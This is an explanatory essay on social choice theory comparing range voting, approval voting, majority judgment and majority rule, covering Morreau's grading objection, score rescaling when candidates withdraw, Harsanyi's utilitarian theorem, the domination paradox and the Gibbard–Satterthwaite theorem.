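Morreau's *Grading in Groups* shows what can go wrong when graders use the same grades but apply different standards. In its example, two teachers mark tests out of 100 and convert the marks to letters. Mr. Easy gives a B for marks as low as 60, while Ms. Measly requires 85 for a B and may give a D for a mark as high as 65.

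| | Mr. Easy | Ms. Measly | Total mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 63, grade B | 88, grade B | 151 |
| Jill | 89, grade B | 64, grade D | 153 |

Jack has the better grades, but Jill has the higher total. Someone who saw only the letters would have no way of knowing this.

Morreau proves a general result about this problem. Suppose we know nothing about where each grader draws the line between one grade and the next. Their grades then tell us only how each of them ranks the candidates. Under conditions adapted from Arrow's, no rule for combining the grades can guarantee a result that agrees with the graders' underlying opinions, whatever reasonable method we would have used to combine those opinions directly. ("Reasonable" here means that the method satisfies independence.)

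This doesn't refute Balinski and Laraki's theorem, which concerns only the grades on the ballots. Morreau also gives an example where the graders share known standards and a simple rule meets all the conditions while always agreeing with their opinions. Millions of voters may not share standards closely enough, and the escape from Arrow's theorem is worth much less if they don't.

### What happens if C withdraws?

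Even with comparable ratings, the stronger version of independence holds only if voters keep their ratings when the list of candidates changes. Suppose C, who came last under range voting, withdraws. If nobody changes a score, B still beats A by 360 to 275. But if voters use the whole scale for the two who remain, giving 5 to the one they prefer and 0 to the other, A beats B by 325 to 175.

| Method | C withdraws, scores unchanged | C withdraws, scores stretched |
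|---|---|---|
| Range voting | B, 360 to 275 | A, 325 to 175 |
| Approval voting (3 or more) | B, 75 to 65 | A, 65 to 35 |
| Majority judgment | B, grade 4 to 3 | A, grade 5 to 0 |

Stretching the scores to fill the scale doesn't change the winner while C is still running. Only the third group leaves part of the scale unused, since its lowest score is 1. If we stretch its scores to 5 for C, 2.5 for A and 0 for B, B still beats A by 335 to 262.5. The reversal happens because the first group gave B a 4 on a scale with C at the bottom, and B becomes that group's worst candidate once C leaves.

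If voters always stretch their scores to the full range, range voting with two candidates gives the same winner as a majority vote. A would beat B by 325 to 175, B would beat C by 375 to 125, and C would beat A by 300 to 200. Each election has a clear winner, but together the results repeat the majority cycle. Whoever wins the three-way election would lose to one of the others if the remaining candidate withdrew.

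The result can change even if most voters keep their scores. If 22 of the 40 voters in the first group lowered B from 4 to 0 and everyone else kept their scores, B's total would fall to 272 and A would win with 275.

Balinski and Laraki accept that Arrow's paradox returns if voters change their grades when candidates join or leave the race. They respond that grades should be absolute. On a majority judgment ballot, voters judge what kind of president each candidate would make, rather than how pleased they would be if that candidate won.

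Balinski and Laraki illustrate the difference with the French presidential election of 2002. Left-wing voters would have hated to see the conservative Jacques Chirac defeat the Socialist Lionel Jospin. After Jospin was eliminated, they were delighted to see Chirac defeat the far-right Jean-Marie Le Pen. Their satisfaction with a Chirac victory depended on the alternative, but Balinski and Laraki think most of them would have graded him Fair or Poor in either case. Morreau doubts that voters share standards, but he agrees that these voters' estimate of Chirac probably didn't depend much on his opponents.

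Voters may grade candidates relative to one another. Morreau points out that what people mean by expressions such as "very good" varies with the occasion, and the other candidates may well be part of the occasion. Voters have even less reason to keep their scores fixed on a numerical scale with no description of what a 4 means.

Approval voting has a similar problem. Balinski and Laraki note that voters whose favourite withdraws may decide to approve someone else. Under Weber's rule, voters approve every candidate who is better than the average of the field, so their approvals depend on who is running. When C withdraws in our example, the first group's average rises from 3 to 4.5, so its members stop approving B.

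Voters may also regrade for tactical reasons. If only A and B remain, a range voter who scores them 5 and 4 adds one point to A's lead, while an opponent who scores them 0 and 5 subtracts five. The first voter has good reason to lower B's score, even if their opinion of B hasn't changed.

In a French poll in April 2011, 991 registered voters graded twelve possible presidential candidates on a seven-grade scale. Balinski and Laraki report that about three-quarters never used the top grade, Outstanding, and half used neither Outstanding nor Excellent. One in five gave nobody a grade above Acceptable. This is good evidence that most of these voters didn't stretch their grades to the top of the scale, since anyone who did would have graded their favourite Outstanding.

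The poll is weaker evidence that voters would have kept the same grades for a different list of candidates. A voter might call the best of a weak field Good but call the same person only Acceptable in a stronger one. The poll also doesn't show what would happen at the bottom of the scale, where the reversal in our electorate begins. In the poll, 55.6 percent of voters gave Marine Le Pen the lowest grade, To Reject. If she had withdrawn, some of them might have lowered another candidate's grade.

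The wording of the question matters. In a March 2007 poll that Balinski and Laraki cite, 60 percent of respondents said the centrist François Bayrou would make a good president, but only 28 percent wanted him to win. A ballot that asks about merit therefore has a better chance of getting stable answers than one that only asks for a number.

These polls make it unlikely that most voters would stretch their grades fully when they have nothing to gain from it. They don't rule out smaller adjustments, which could still decide a close election. A direct test would randomly assign voters to grade either the full list of candidates or a shorter one, then compare the grades for the candidates on both lists.

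## Can one voter's ratings be compared with another's?

The rated methods escape Arrow's theorem only if one voter's ratings are comparable with another's. Range voting also treats ratings as quantities, so the step from 1 to 2 counts as much as the step from 4 to 5. Whether these assumptions are reasonable depends on what a rating measures.

### Order and equal steps

On an ordinal scale, a higher number means more of something, but the steps may be unequal. Balinski and Laraki give the example of the pain scale from 0 to 10. Each number has a verbal description, but we can't equate a rise from 2 to 3 with a rise from 8 to 9. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal gaps mean equal amounts. Sums and averages make sense only on an interval scale, while finding a median requires only the order.

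Some organisations that add up marks try to build an interval scale. In the decathlon, cutting a 100-metre time from 12 seconds to 11 earns 210 extra points, but cutting it from 11 to 10 earns 235, because the second improvement is harder. Danish school grades are unevenly spaced for a similar reason. A grade of 10 covers 8.5 to 11, which is a quarter of the passing range from 2 to 12, and a quarter of passing students are supposed to earn it. Balinski and Laraki prove that for some distributions of students, no set of numbers can make every grade's share of the range match its share of students. The method also requires an agreed distribution to start from, which an election doesn't have.

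Switching to the Danish values reversed one range-voting result among our 100 voters. A smaller example shows how this happens. Three voters grade two candidates, X and Y, as Excellent, Good, Fair or Poor. We can number these grades either 3, 2, 1 and 0 or 5, 4, 1 and 0.

| | Grades | Total with 3, 2, 1, 0 | Total with 5, 4, 1, 0 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Excellent, Fair, Fair | 5 | 7 | Fair |
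| Y | Good, Good, Poor | 4 | 8 | Good |

Range voting elects X with the first numbering and Y with the second, which has a wider gap between Good and Fair. Majority judgment elects Y with both numberings.

Some results are harder to change. With our 100 voters' original scores, if we raise only the value of the top score, A doesn't overtake B until a 5 is worth more than 22 points.

### Units and standards

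Range voting needs a common unit across voters, because one voter's steps may be larger than another's even if each voter's own steps are equal. If a point from the 35 voters who prefer B stood for only half as much as a point from anyone else, their 175-point lead for B would shrink to 87.5. That is less than the other 65 voters' 90-point lead for A, so A would win.

Score voting doesn't require voters to grade by a common standard. Suppose the 40 voters in the first group are strict graders, who give A a 4 and B a 3 where others with the same opinions would give 5 and 4. B still leads A by 85 points, 320 to 235. Majority judgment doesn't require a common unit, but it does require voters to mean the same thing by each grade. With these strict graders, A and B now share a majority-grade of 3, and A wins the tie-break.

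### Scores as welfare

Utilitarians would read a voter's score for a candidate as a measure of how well off the voter would be if that candidate won. The candidate with the highest total would then do the most good overall. The usual argument for adding the scores is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

The theorem concerns lotteries, such as an 80 percent chance of A and a 20 percent chance of C. Lotteries give equal steps between scores a definite meaning. If the first group's scores of 5, 4 and 0 have equal steps, its members are indifferent between this lottery and getting B for certain, because the lottery's average score is also 4. Economists call scores with this property von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

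Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, set out a modern version. It assumes that each person ranks lotteries consistently and values each one by its average utility, and that the ranking made on society's behalf does the same. Society must also prefer one lottery to another if nobody finds it worse and somebody finds it better. If people's preferences are varied enough, society's utility for any outcome x must then take the form

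V(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c,

where the u's are the individuals' utilities, the w's are positive weights and c is a constant.

If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be too, so society's utility can depend only on the individuals' utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's utility for the coin toss is halfway between their utilities for the two lotteries, and society's must be halfway as well. Society's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant.

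Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't identify the weights. We can multiply one voter's utilities by ten and divide that voter's weight by ten without changing the weighted sum. Yet the choice between A and B can depend on the weights.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected, more basically, that the utilities may not measure welfare at all. The utilities show only which gambles a voter would accept. Someone who prefers B for certain to a chance of A may do so because they dislike risk, not because they expect to be almost as well off under B. If equal gains in utility are not equal gains in welfare, a weighted sum of utilities is not a sum of welfare.

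Karni and Weymark reply by treating the link between these utilities and welfare as a moral judgement, and they concede that their arguments for it are contentious. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, interpret the weights as showing how a planner trades one person's chances against another's. On either view, giving every voter's points the same weight is a decision about fairness. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't show that the weights should be equal, so it doesn't establish that the range-voting winner is best for the electorate.

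### Equal shares of influence

Another defence starts from fairness. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, rescale each person's utilities so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1, then add them. They prove that this is the only rule satisfying a weakened set of Arrow's conditions. They mainly weaken independence, so that the collective ranking can respond to strength of preference.

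The rescaling sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that this stops people from overshadowing others by reporting extremely high utilities. Karni and Weymark reach the same rule by adding an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's conditions. If two people disagree about two lotteries, equally strongly on the scale from 0 to 1, and everyone else is indifferent, the added condition requires society to be indifferent too. One person's weighted gain must then cancel the other's weighted loss, so their weights must be equal.

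A voter who barely cares who wins gets the same unit as one whose livelihood depends on the result. Karni and Weymark accept this and follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who held that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". The principle is easier to accept in an election than in a calculation of welfare, since elections already give each of these voters one vote.

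A harder problem is that the 0 and the 1 depend on which outcomes we include. Peitler and Schlag distinguish a version of the rule that rescales over the available options from one that rescales over every conceivable option. They argue that this dependence on context can be useful, and borrow an example from Pearce about five children. Under one option, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured of a fatal illness. The four prefer the first option. To see how little they would lose under the second, we have to include other outcomes in the comparison, such as their own deaths.

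Dhillon and Mertens likewise argue, in general terms, that judging whether one person's preference is stronger than another's requires comparisons with further alternatives. But the example also shows that the result can depend heavily on which options we rescale over. If we rescale over the two available options alone, every child has a full unit at stake, and the extra toys win by four to one.

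The same applies to an election in which voters stretch their scores to fit the candidates on the ballot, which is why A overtakes B when C withdraws and everyone rescales. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, suggest that voters might instead imagine one absolutely good and one absolutely bad candidate and place the real ones between them. These voters could keep their scores when someone withdraws. But they might never use the top score, and would then have less than the full unit of influence, so range voting can't guarantee both stable scores and equal influence.

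Peitler and Schlag's proof that only this rule meets their conditions also requires many possible alternatives, at least 204 for 100 voters. With fewer than 201, other rules can meet the same conditions. The theorem is therefore a weak argument for rescaling in an ordinary election, unless the possible alternatives include many people who could have stood but didn't.

### A common language of merit

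Balinski and Laraki describe the grades in majority judgment as an ordinal scale of merit, not a measure of utility. The grades therefore don't need to be equally spaced or share a common unit of welfare.

The March 2007 polls about Bayrou support the distinction between merit and preference. Among the three leading candidates, he came first when pollsters asked who would make a good president and last when they asked whom people wished to win. This raises the question of which answer an election should count, since someone can think Bayrou well qualified and still have good reasons to want another candidate in office.

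Morreau's objection still applies because voters may have different standards for the same grade. Laraki replies that other ballots have this problem too. If two people rank a candidate first, one may think the candidate excellent and the other mediocre, so two grades of Excellent have more in common than two first places.

That is a fair point about how much a ballot tells us, but it only partly answers the objection. A Condorcet method uses only each voter's own comparisons between candidates, so a first place doesn't have to mean the same thing to every voter. Majority judgment, however, depends on voters giving the grades the same meaning. In our electorate, a difference of one grade in one group's standards changed the winner.

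Grading in words doesn't guarantee that voters will judge merit, either. *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023) describes how Parisians help allocate part of the city's budget. In 2022 about 150,000 people graded projects on a four-step scale from "I love it" to "I'm not convinced" (in French), and the city allocated 82 million euros. Those grades record how much people like a project, which is closer to preference than to merit.

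### How the scale changes the grades

If scores recorded a fixed quantity in voters' minds, relabelling the scale wouldn't matter. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017), in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, tested this during the first round of the 2012 French presidential election. They invited 4,319 voters at five polling stations to cast extra, unofficial ballots, and 2,340 agreed. Each participant cast an approval ballot and a range ballot, which used the scores 0, 1 and 2 in Saint-Étienne, −1, 0 and 1 in Louvigny, and 0 to 20 in Strasbourg. The researchers weighted the results to match the national vote, using the 1,294 participants who gave usable answers about their official vote.

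The three-point scales from 0 to 2 and from −1 to 1 are mathematically equivalent, because adding one to every score on the second scale converts it to the first. But after this adjustment, the average score was 0.82 on the scale from −1 to 1 and 0.56 on the scale from 0 to 2. Marine Le Pen came fifth of ten candidates on the scale from 0 to 2 but eighth on the scale from −1 to 1.

Part of the gap arose because a blank counted as 0, which was the middle score on one scale and the lowest on the other. To avoid this problem, Baujard and colleagues looked at the candidates each voter had approved, since few voters would have left these blank. On the scale from −1 to 1, 73 percent of voters gave the top score to everyone they approved. On the scale from 0 to 2, 53 percent gave at least one approved candidate only the middle score. Many voters apparently thought that supporting a candidate required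 a score above zero.

Changing the scores' numerical values after the vote couldn't remove the difference between the scales' results. On the scale from −1 to 1, the top score had to be raised to at least 7.5 for Le Pen to overtake all the minor candidates, and at that value Bayrou had dropped from second place to fourth. Medians also differed between the scales. In the published figures, four minor candidates had the lowest grade as their median on one scale and the middle grade on the other, although the treatment of blanks explains some of this.

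The length of the scale mattered less. When the researchers divided the scores from 0 to 20 into three equal bands, the bands contained 60, 23 and 17 percent of the scores, almost the same as the shares for 0, 1 and 2 on the shorter scale. But voters favored multiples of five on the long scale. Leaving zeros aside, about 42 percent of their scores were 5, 10, 15 or 20. French schools mark out of 20, often with 10 as the pass mark, so these numbers were already familiar to voters.

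The order of the scores was more reliable. Fewer than 4 percent of voters using a three-point scale scored a candidate they had not approved above one they had, compared with 8.9 percent of those using the long scale. These results support using ratings only to rank candidates more than they support adding them.

The 2012 experiment compared different towns, which may have affected the results. During the 2017 presidential election, Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon distributed the ballots at random within each polling area and counted blanks as the lowest score. Among 1,016 participants in Strasbourg, a negative grade again helped minor candidates. On the three-point scales, Jacques Cheminade's adjusted average rose from 0.14 to 0.37, while Le Pen's rose only from 0.15 to 0.18. Voters were often willing to give an obscure candidate the lowest score when it was 0, but not when it was −1.

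In Hérouville, 661 participants rated candidates on a scale of either 0 to 3 or 0 to 5. The major candidates' average scores, as a share of the maximum, hardly differed between the two scales. But 83.5 percent of voters used the full range of the shorter scale, while only 65 percent used the full range of the longer one, and the rest usually gave nobody the top score. A voter who gives scores only from 0 to 3 on the longer scale can add at most three points to one candidate's lead over another, while a voter who uses the full range can add five.

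Sylvain Spinelli, who heads a French association that campaigns for range voting, defends this as a way for voters to "abstain just a bit". That defence applies only to voters who understand that they are giving up some influence, and Spinelli accepts that some may confuse voting with marking schoolwork. Officials could stretch every ballot to the full range, but that would overrule voters who meant to hold back. Much of the effect would cancel out if cautious scorers were spread evenly among the candidates' supporters, but if they were concentrated in one camp, its candidate could lose because its supporters scored cautiously. The Hérouville figures don't show how cautious scorers were distributed.

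## Should strength of preference be able to override a majority?

Even if one voter's points meant the same as another's, a community would still have to decide whether a few strong preferences should outweigh many weak ones. The cycle among our 100 voters makes this question hard to isolate, because every candidate loses to another. Suppose instead that the 35 voters who like only B swap their scores for A and C, giving A a 1 and C a 0. A now beats B by 65 to 35 and C by 75 to 25, which makes A the Condorcet winner. B still wins under range voting (360 to 310), approval voting with a cutoff of 3 (75 to 65) and majority judgment (4 to 3).

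A loses under range voting because B's supporters care more. The 65 voters who prefer A give A a combined lead of 90 points, about 1.4 each. The 35 who prefer B give B a lead of 140, or 4 each. If a majority is k times as large as the minority, the minority wins under range voting when its average lead is more than k times the majority's. Here the majority is 1.9 times as large, and the minority's average lead is 2.9 times the majority's.

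The scale limits how small such a minority can be. On a scale from 0 to 5 in whole points, the weakest preference a voter can report between A and B is 1 point and the strongest is 5, so the minority needs more than a sixth of the voters. On a scale from 0 to 100, one percent can be enough.

Majority judgment doesn't measure the gaps between a voter's grades. Of the 75 voters who give B at least a 4, 40 prefer A, but the method compares only the two majority-grades and ignores that most voters rank A higher.

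### The case for majority rule

The best-known argument for majority rule between two candidates is May's theorem. It shows that majority rule is the only method that always gives a result, treats all voters alike and both candidates alike, and puts a tied or leading candidate ahead whenever a voter moves in that candidate's favour.

May's theorem can't be used to decide whether strength of preference should count, because one of its conditions is that each voter reports only either a preference for one candidate or indifference. Balinski and Laraki quote a footnote in which May admitted that "the realism of this condition may be questioned".

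With two candidates, majority rule also gives voters no reason to lie, because a voter who prefers A can best help A by voting for A. Any rule that gives more weight to stronger preferences relies on voters to report that strength honestly.

A third argument treats an election as a search for the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces it to Condorcet's work of 1785. Suppose one of two options is correct, and each voter independently has the same chance, above one half, of choosing it. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 64.8 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each voter is right only 40 percent of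 the time, the majority in the group of 101 is wrong about 98 percent of the time.

Balinski and Laraki accept this argument for juries, where a defendant either is or isn't guilty. They reject it for most elections, because they think voters can disagree without any of them being mistaken.

### Dahl's intensity problem

In 1956 the American political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether majority rule still makes sense when a minority cares much more than the majority does. He also asked whether anyone could design rules to stop an apathetic majority from overriding an intense minority, a situation he compared to the tyranny James Madison had feared. He proposed no such rules, but he suggested that people's statements about their feelings could provide a scale of intensity.

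Majority rule counts how many people prefer each option, while a utilitarian also considers how much each person gains or loses. The two agree if both sides care equally on average. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) discusses two reasons to hope that they usually agree. The social choice theorist Marcus Pivato described agreement as a mild assumption about the electorate. Ely conjectured that voluntary turnout helps, because people who care little tend to stay at home. If each of our voters turned out with a probability proportional to the gap between their ratings of A and B, the expected votes would favour B by 140 to 90, the same ratio as under range voting. This is optimistic, because real turnout also depends on age, habit and the distance to the polling station.

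Balinski and Laraki offer majority judgment as a possible solution and point out that Dahl never said how large the intense minority had to be. On their three-grade scale, suppose half of the majority gives A the top grade and B the middle one, and the other half gives A the middle grade and B the bottom one. The minority gives B the top grade and A the bottom one. Majority judgment then elects B if the minority is more than a third of the electorate, and A if it is less. Range voting with equally spaced points has the same threshold.

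Majority judgment doesn't always side with an intense minority, however. Balinski and Laraki give this example with seven voters:

| Voters | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Excellent | Poor |
| 4 | Fair | Good |

The three voters prefer A by four grades (Very Good lies between Excellent and Good), while the four prefer B by one. Balinski and Laraki call this a typical example of what Dahl had in mind. Yet majority judgment, like majority rule, elects B, whose majority-grade is Good while A's is Fair. If the grades are worth 0 to 6 points, range voting elects A by 23 to 15. Dahl's problem is therefore a much better argument for adding scores than for comparing medians.

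### The domination paradox

Balinski and Laraki have another objection to majority rule, which doesn't require anyone to measure gaps. One candidate's grades dominate another's if, at every level of the scale, at least as many voters give the first candidate that grade or better, and at some level more do. Laraki gives this example:

| | Excellent | Acceptable | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 36% | 24% |
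| B | 36% | 34% | 30% |

A has more of both better grades and fewer of the worst, so Laraki says any good method must elect A. But the ballots could look like this:

| Share of voters | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Excellent | Acceptable |
| 30% | Excellent | Inadequate |
| 36% | Acceptable | Excellent |
| 24% | Inadequate | Acceptable |

The last two groups prefer B, so B wins a majority vote by 60 to 40. Balinski and Laraki call this the domination paradox. Range voting and majority judgment both avoid it.

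Laraki's conclusion depends on a premise also used in Balinski and Laraki's theorem about grades: moving grades between voters must not change the winner if each candidate's totals stay the same. An electorate in which 60 percent prefer B can have the same totals as one in which 10 percent prefer A, nobody prefers B and everyone else grades them equally. A should obviously win in the second electorate, so if only the totals matter, A must also win in the first.

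The premise follows from equal treatment of voters and candidates together with independence, so anyone who rejects it has to give up one of those conditions. An advocate of majority rule will give up independence, at least in the strong form that Balinski and Laraki use. Equal treatment alone lets us exchange two voters' whole ballots, but we also need independence to exchange only their grades for A, which can turn a voter who prefers B into one who prefers A.

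There is a good argument for the premise if the grades measure how well each voter would fare. Someone who didn't know which voter they would turn out to be would choose A, who offers a better chance of an Excellent result and a smaller risk of an Inadequate one. But this argument works only if the grades mean the same thing to everyone. Suppose the last 24 percent are strict graders, and others with the same opinions would have graded A Acceptable and B Excellent. If everyone used the others' standard, 60 percent would grade B Excellent and A would no longer dominate. The majority for B is the same either way, because each voter's strictness affects both candidates.

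Balinski and Laraki use the 2012 French poll to argue that the paradox is a real danger. François Hollande's grades dominated those of his conservative rival, Nicolas Sarkozy, but if the same grades had been distributed differently among voters, Sarkozy could have had a majority of 59.57 percent to 26.19. On the actual ballots, about 47 percent graded Hollande higher and 40 percent graded Sarkozy higher, and Hollande went on to win the runoff. The example shows that domination and majority rule can conflict, although they agreed in this poll.

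### When 98 voters out of 100 lose

If the totals are all that matter, majority judgment can also overrule an almost unanimous electorate:

| Voters | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 49 | 3 | 0 |

B wins with a median of 5 to A's 4, although 98 of the 100 voters prefer A. These numbers appear in a mailing-list post by Jameson Quinn, a researcher who supports STAR voting. The post summarises a critique by Felsenthal and Machover, *The Majority Judgement voting procedure* (2008). Using the mean instead would elect A, by 6.45 to 3.53.

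Strength of preference can't justify this result, because 98 voters prefer A by three points each and the other two prefer B by only one. B wins because the 49 generous voters rate both candidates above the middle of the range and the 49 harsh voters rate both below it. Neither group's preference for A affects which median is higher, so the other two voters decide the winner.

*The strange "Majority Judgment"* (Laslier, 2018) gives a starker example, in which 100 of 101 voters prefer A by nine points out of 20, the remaining voter prefers B by one point, and B again wins. Laslier explains that choosing the best median means finding the half of the electorate that is easiest to please and ignoring the rest. In Quinn's example, 51 voters give B at least a 5, but fewer than 51 give A more than a 4. The 49 voters who give B a 0 could not lower B's median any further.

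The name "majority judgment" refers to how majorities view a single candidate's grade, not to a majority's choice between candidates. With an odd number of voters, as Dietrich and List (2026) state in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, the median is the only grade that one majority considers not too high and another considers not too low. That is a good reason to use the median as the electorate's verdict on one candidate, but a majority may still prefer a candidate with a lower median.

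Laslier borrows a more political example from Warren Smith, modelled on the American presidential election of 2000. It uses scores out of 20.

| Voters | Gore | Nader | Bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 48 | 2 | 0 | 20 |

Gore is the Condorcet winner and has the highest mean rating. Nader has the highest median rating, at 6 to Gore's 4 and Bush's 0, although 97 voters prefer Gore to Nader.

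The problem can also arise when voters prefer candidates who are closer to them. Laslier imagines voters on a line from 0 (left) to 1 (right), with 49 percent spread evenly along the left half and 51 percent along the right. The median voter is at 0.51, and a candidate there would beat any other. But if grades fall with distance, a candidate near 0.75 gets the highest median grade, because the shortest stretch of the line that holds half the voters lies entirely in the right half. This candidate would lose to the centrist by about 62 to 38, and voters on the far left would be the unhappiest. Laraki reports that majority judgment favoured centrists in practice more than plurality did, but less than range voting or Condorcet methods. Real grades depend on more than distance, but Laslier's model is a reason to doubt that medians protect intense minorities.

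Quinn suggested avoiding the 98-to-2 problem by offering only three grades. The generous voters would then have to give the middle grade to B, and the harsh voters to A, so both groups' preferences would affect the count. Quinn thought this worth the loss of detail and still preferred majority judgment to most alternatives. Balinski and Laraki recommend five to seven grades for large elections, partly because three may be too few to record voters' preferences.

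### Agreement on polarised pairs

Balinski and Laraki reply to such criticism with a theorem about when majority rule should prevail. They call two candidates polarised if no voter gives both of them higher grades than another voter gives them. They prove that majority judgment is the only method that meets their conditions for grades and agrees with majority rule on every polarised pair. The theorem assumes a large electorate without ties and enough grades to express every preference.

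The proof uses the premise about moving grades. Since only the totals matter, we can hand out the grades again in any way we like without changing the winner. Hand out A's grades from best to worst, and B's from worst to best. The pair is now polarised, so the method must follow the majority on these rearranged ballots. For our 100 voters, with the change that made A the Condorcet winner, the result is:

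| Voters | Grade for A | Grade for B | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 1 | A |
| 15 | 5 | 4 | A |
| 25 | 3 | 4 | B |
| 35 | 1 | 5 | B |

B wins by 60 to 40. Going down the table, A's grades fall and B's rise, so the preference can switch from A to B only once, and the candidate with the higher grade at the middle has the majority. The middle voters give A a 3 and B a 4, which are the two candidates' majority-grades. If the middle grades are equal, majority judgment's tie-break picks the candidate whom more voters prefer.

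Majority judgment elects the candidate who would win a majority vote if voters' opinions were as opposed as the grade totals allow. Opinions in Quinn's electorate are far from opposed, because the voters who score A highest also score B highest. Rearranging the grades among those voters to make opinions as opposed as possible turns a 98-to-2 majority for A into a 51-to-49 majority for B.

Balinski and Laraki acknowledge that completely polarised pairs are rare. For Hollande and Sarkozy, the two main rivals in the 2012 poll, they found a polarised group containing about 47 percent of voters. The figure was 72.6 percent for the far-left Philippe Poutou and the far-right Marine Le Pen, but that counts everyone who gave at least one of them the lowest grade, including the 20.76 percent who rejected both. By contrast, voters who graded Poutou higher also tended to give higher grades to Jean-Luc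 Mélenchon, another far-left candidate. Majority judgment is therefore most likely to depart from the majority when the candidates are political allies.

The theorem is a good reason to choose majority judgment over other methods that use only the totals. It also matters for strategy, since voters can't gain by misreporting in a majority vote between two candidates. But it doesn't independently support the premise about moving grades, and someone who rejects that premise can agree with majority rule on every pair.

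### Do grades find the better candidate?

The median of many judgments can be close to the truth. Dietrich and List recall a contest to guess the weight of an ox at an English fair, reported by Francis Galton in 1907. The median of about 800 guesses was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. In *Democracy without Enlightenment* (2020), Morreau proves a jury theorem for median grades and argues that they can show which of two options is better even when most voters would choose the worse one. To see how, suppose A truly deserves Good and B deserves Fair.

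| Voters | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Excellent | Poor |
| 33 | Good | Excellent |
| 33 | Poor | Fair |

Sixty-six voters prefer B, so majority rule gets the wrong answer. But for each candidate, fewer than half the voters rate too high and fewer than half rate too low, so both medians are correct and A wins. Morreau explains in an abstract for the *Computational Social Choice Seminar* (2018) that the theorem restricts how errors are spread across the whole group, rather than requiring any individual to be good at choosing between the two, and that 6,000 voters can be enough.

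Laraki cites this work as showing that majority-grades are more likely than plurality to identify the correct decision. That is too strong, because the result depends on the pattern of errors. If some voters grade every candidate generously and others grade every candidate harshly, each voter can rank the candidates correctly and the median grades can still put them in the wrong order, as in Quinn's example.

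Defenders of Condorcet methods have simulations in which majority rule does better. Darlington's *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (2017) simulates elections in which candidate A stands exactly at the centre of the voters, candidate B stands further out, and ratings fall with distance. When majority rule and the higher median chose different winners, majority rule chose A more than 16 times as often as the higher median did. Its advantage grew with the number of voters and with B's distance from the centre. The simulation fairly tests how efficiently each method uses honest ratings, but it assumes that the most central candidate is the right one and leaves out the unequal strength of feeling that worried Dahl.

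Edelman (2012), in a review of Balinski and Laraki's book, questions whether a candidate has a correct grade. Two voters could agree about a candidate's honesty, policies and likely effects in office, yet one might grade the candidate Excellent and the other To Reject because they disagree about abortion. Balinski and Laraki reply that expert judgement is subjective too. At a wine tasting in Paris in 1976, eleven connoisseurs gave the same wine marks ranging from 2 to 17 out of 20. This shows that experts disagree, but it doesn't answer Edelman, because errors about a shared standard may cancel out in a large group, while a conflict over abortion remains after the votes are counted. Balinski and Laraki also hold that elections seldom have a correct answer, which makes it hard to base the case for grades on a jury theorem.

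When voters disagree about values, the argument for overriding a majority has to be fairness to people with more at stake. Range voting at least counts the stakes that voters report, while majority judgment can elect a candidate whom fewer people prefer, and prefer less strongly. Steven Brams, an advocate of approval voting, doubts that voters would report their stakes honestly. Balinski and Laraki quote his prediction that many voters would give their favourite the highest grade and the most serious rival the lowest. They answer that, with two candidates, widespread exaggeration would at worst elect the majority winner.

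Under range voting, a minority can defeat the majority's choice by exaggerating its preferences if the majority scores honestly. Suppose 60 voters score A at 5 and B at 3, while 40 score A at 3 and B at 5. If these scores are honest, A, the majority's choice, wins by 420 to 380. If only the 40 exaggerate, lowering A to 0, B wins by 380 to 300.

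## How can voters gain by misreporting a ranking?

The 40 voters in the last example gained by exaggerating their scores. Voters can't do that on a ranked ballot, but they can still put the candidates in a false order. In 1961 Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson wrote that it seemed unlikely that there was any voting method in which this could never help. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved them right in separate papers, published in 1973 and 1975.

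### What Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns methods that elect exactly one candidate from ranked ballots without using chance. Suppose there are at least three candidates and voters may hold any ranking. According to Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, the method must then have at least one of these features:

- One particular voter's favourite always wins.
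- At least one candidate can never win, whatever the ballots.
- For some set of rankings, a voter can get a better result by misreporting.

The first two are unacceptable in a public election, so every usable ranked method has the third.

In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved that if a voting method without chance has at least three possible outcomes and nobody can dictate the result, then some voter, with some preferences, has no ballot that is best whatever the others do. The theorem applies to any such procedure in which people's choices together determine an outcome. It therefore covers methods that use scores, grades or approvals as well as rankings, even though rated methods can escape Arrow's theorem.

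Under approval voting, a voter who likes A best, B almost as much and C not at all should approve only A if the close race is between A and B, but both A and B if it is between B and C. Both ballots are sincere by the usual definition, so the voter can choose between them strategically without lying. Vlek (2009) points out in *Allan Gibbard* that Gibbard's general framework doesn't specify which ballot is the honest one.

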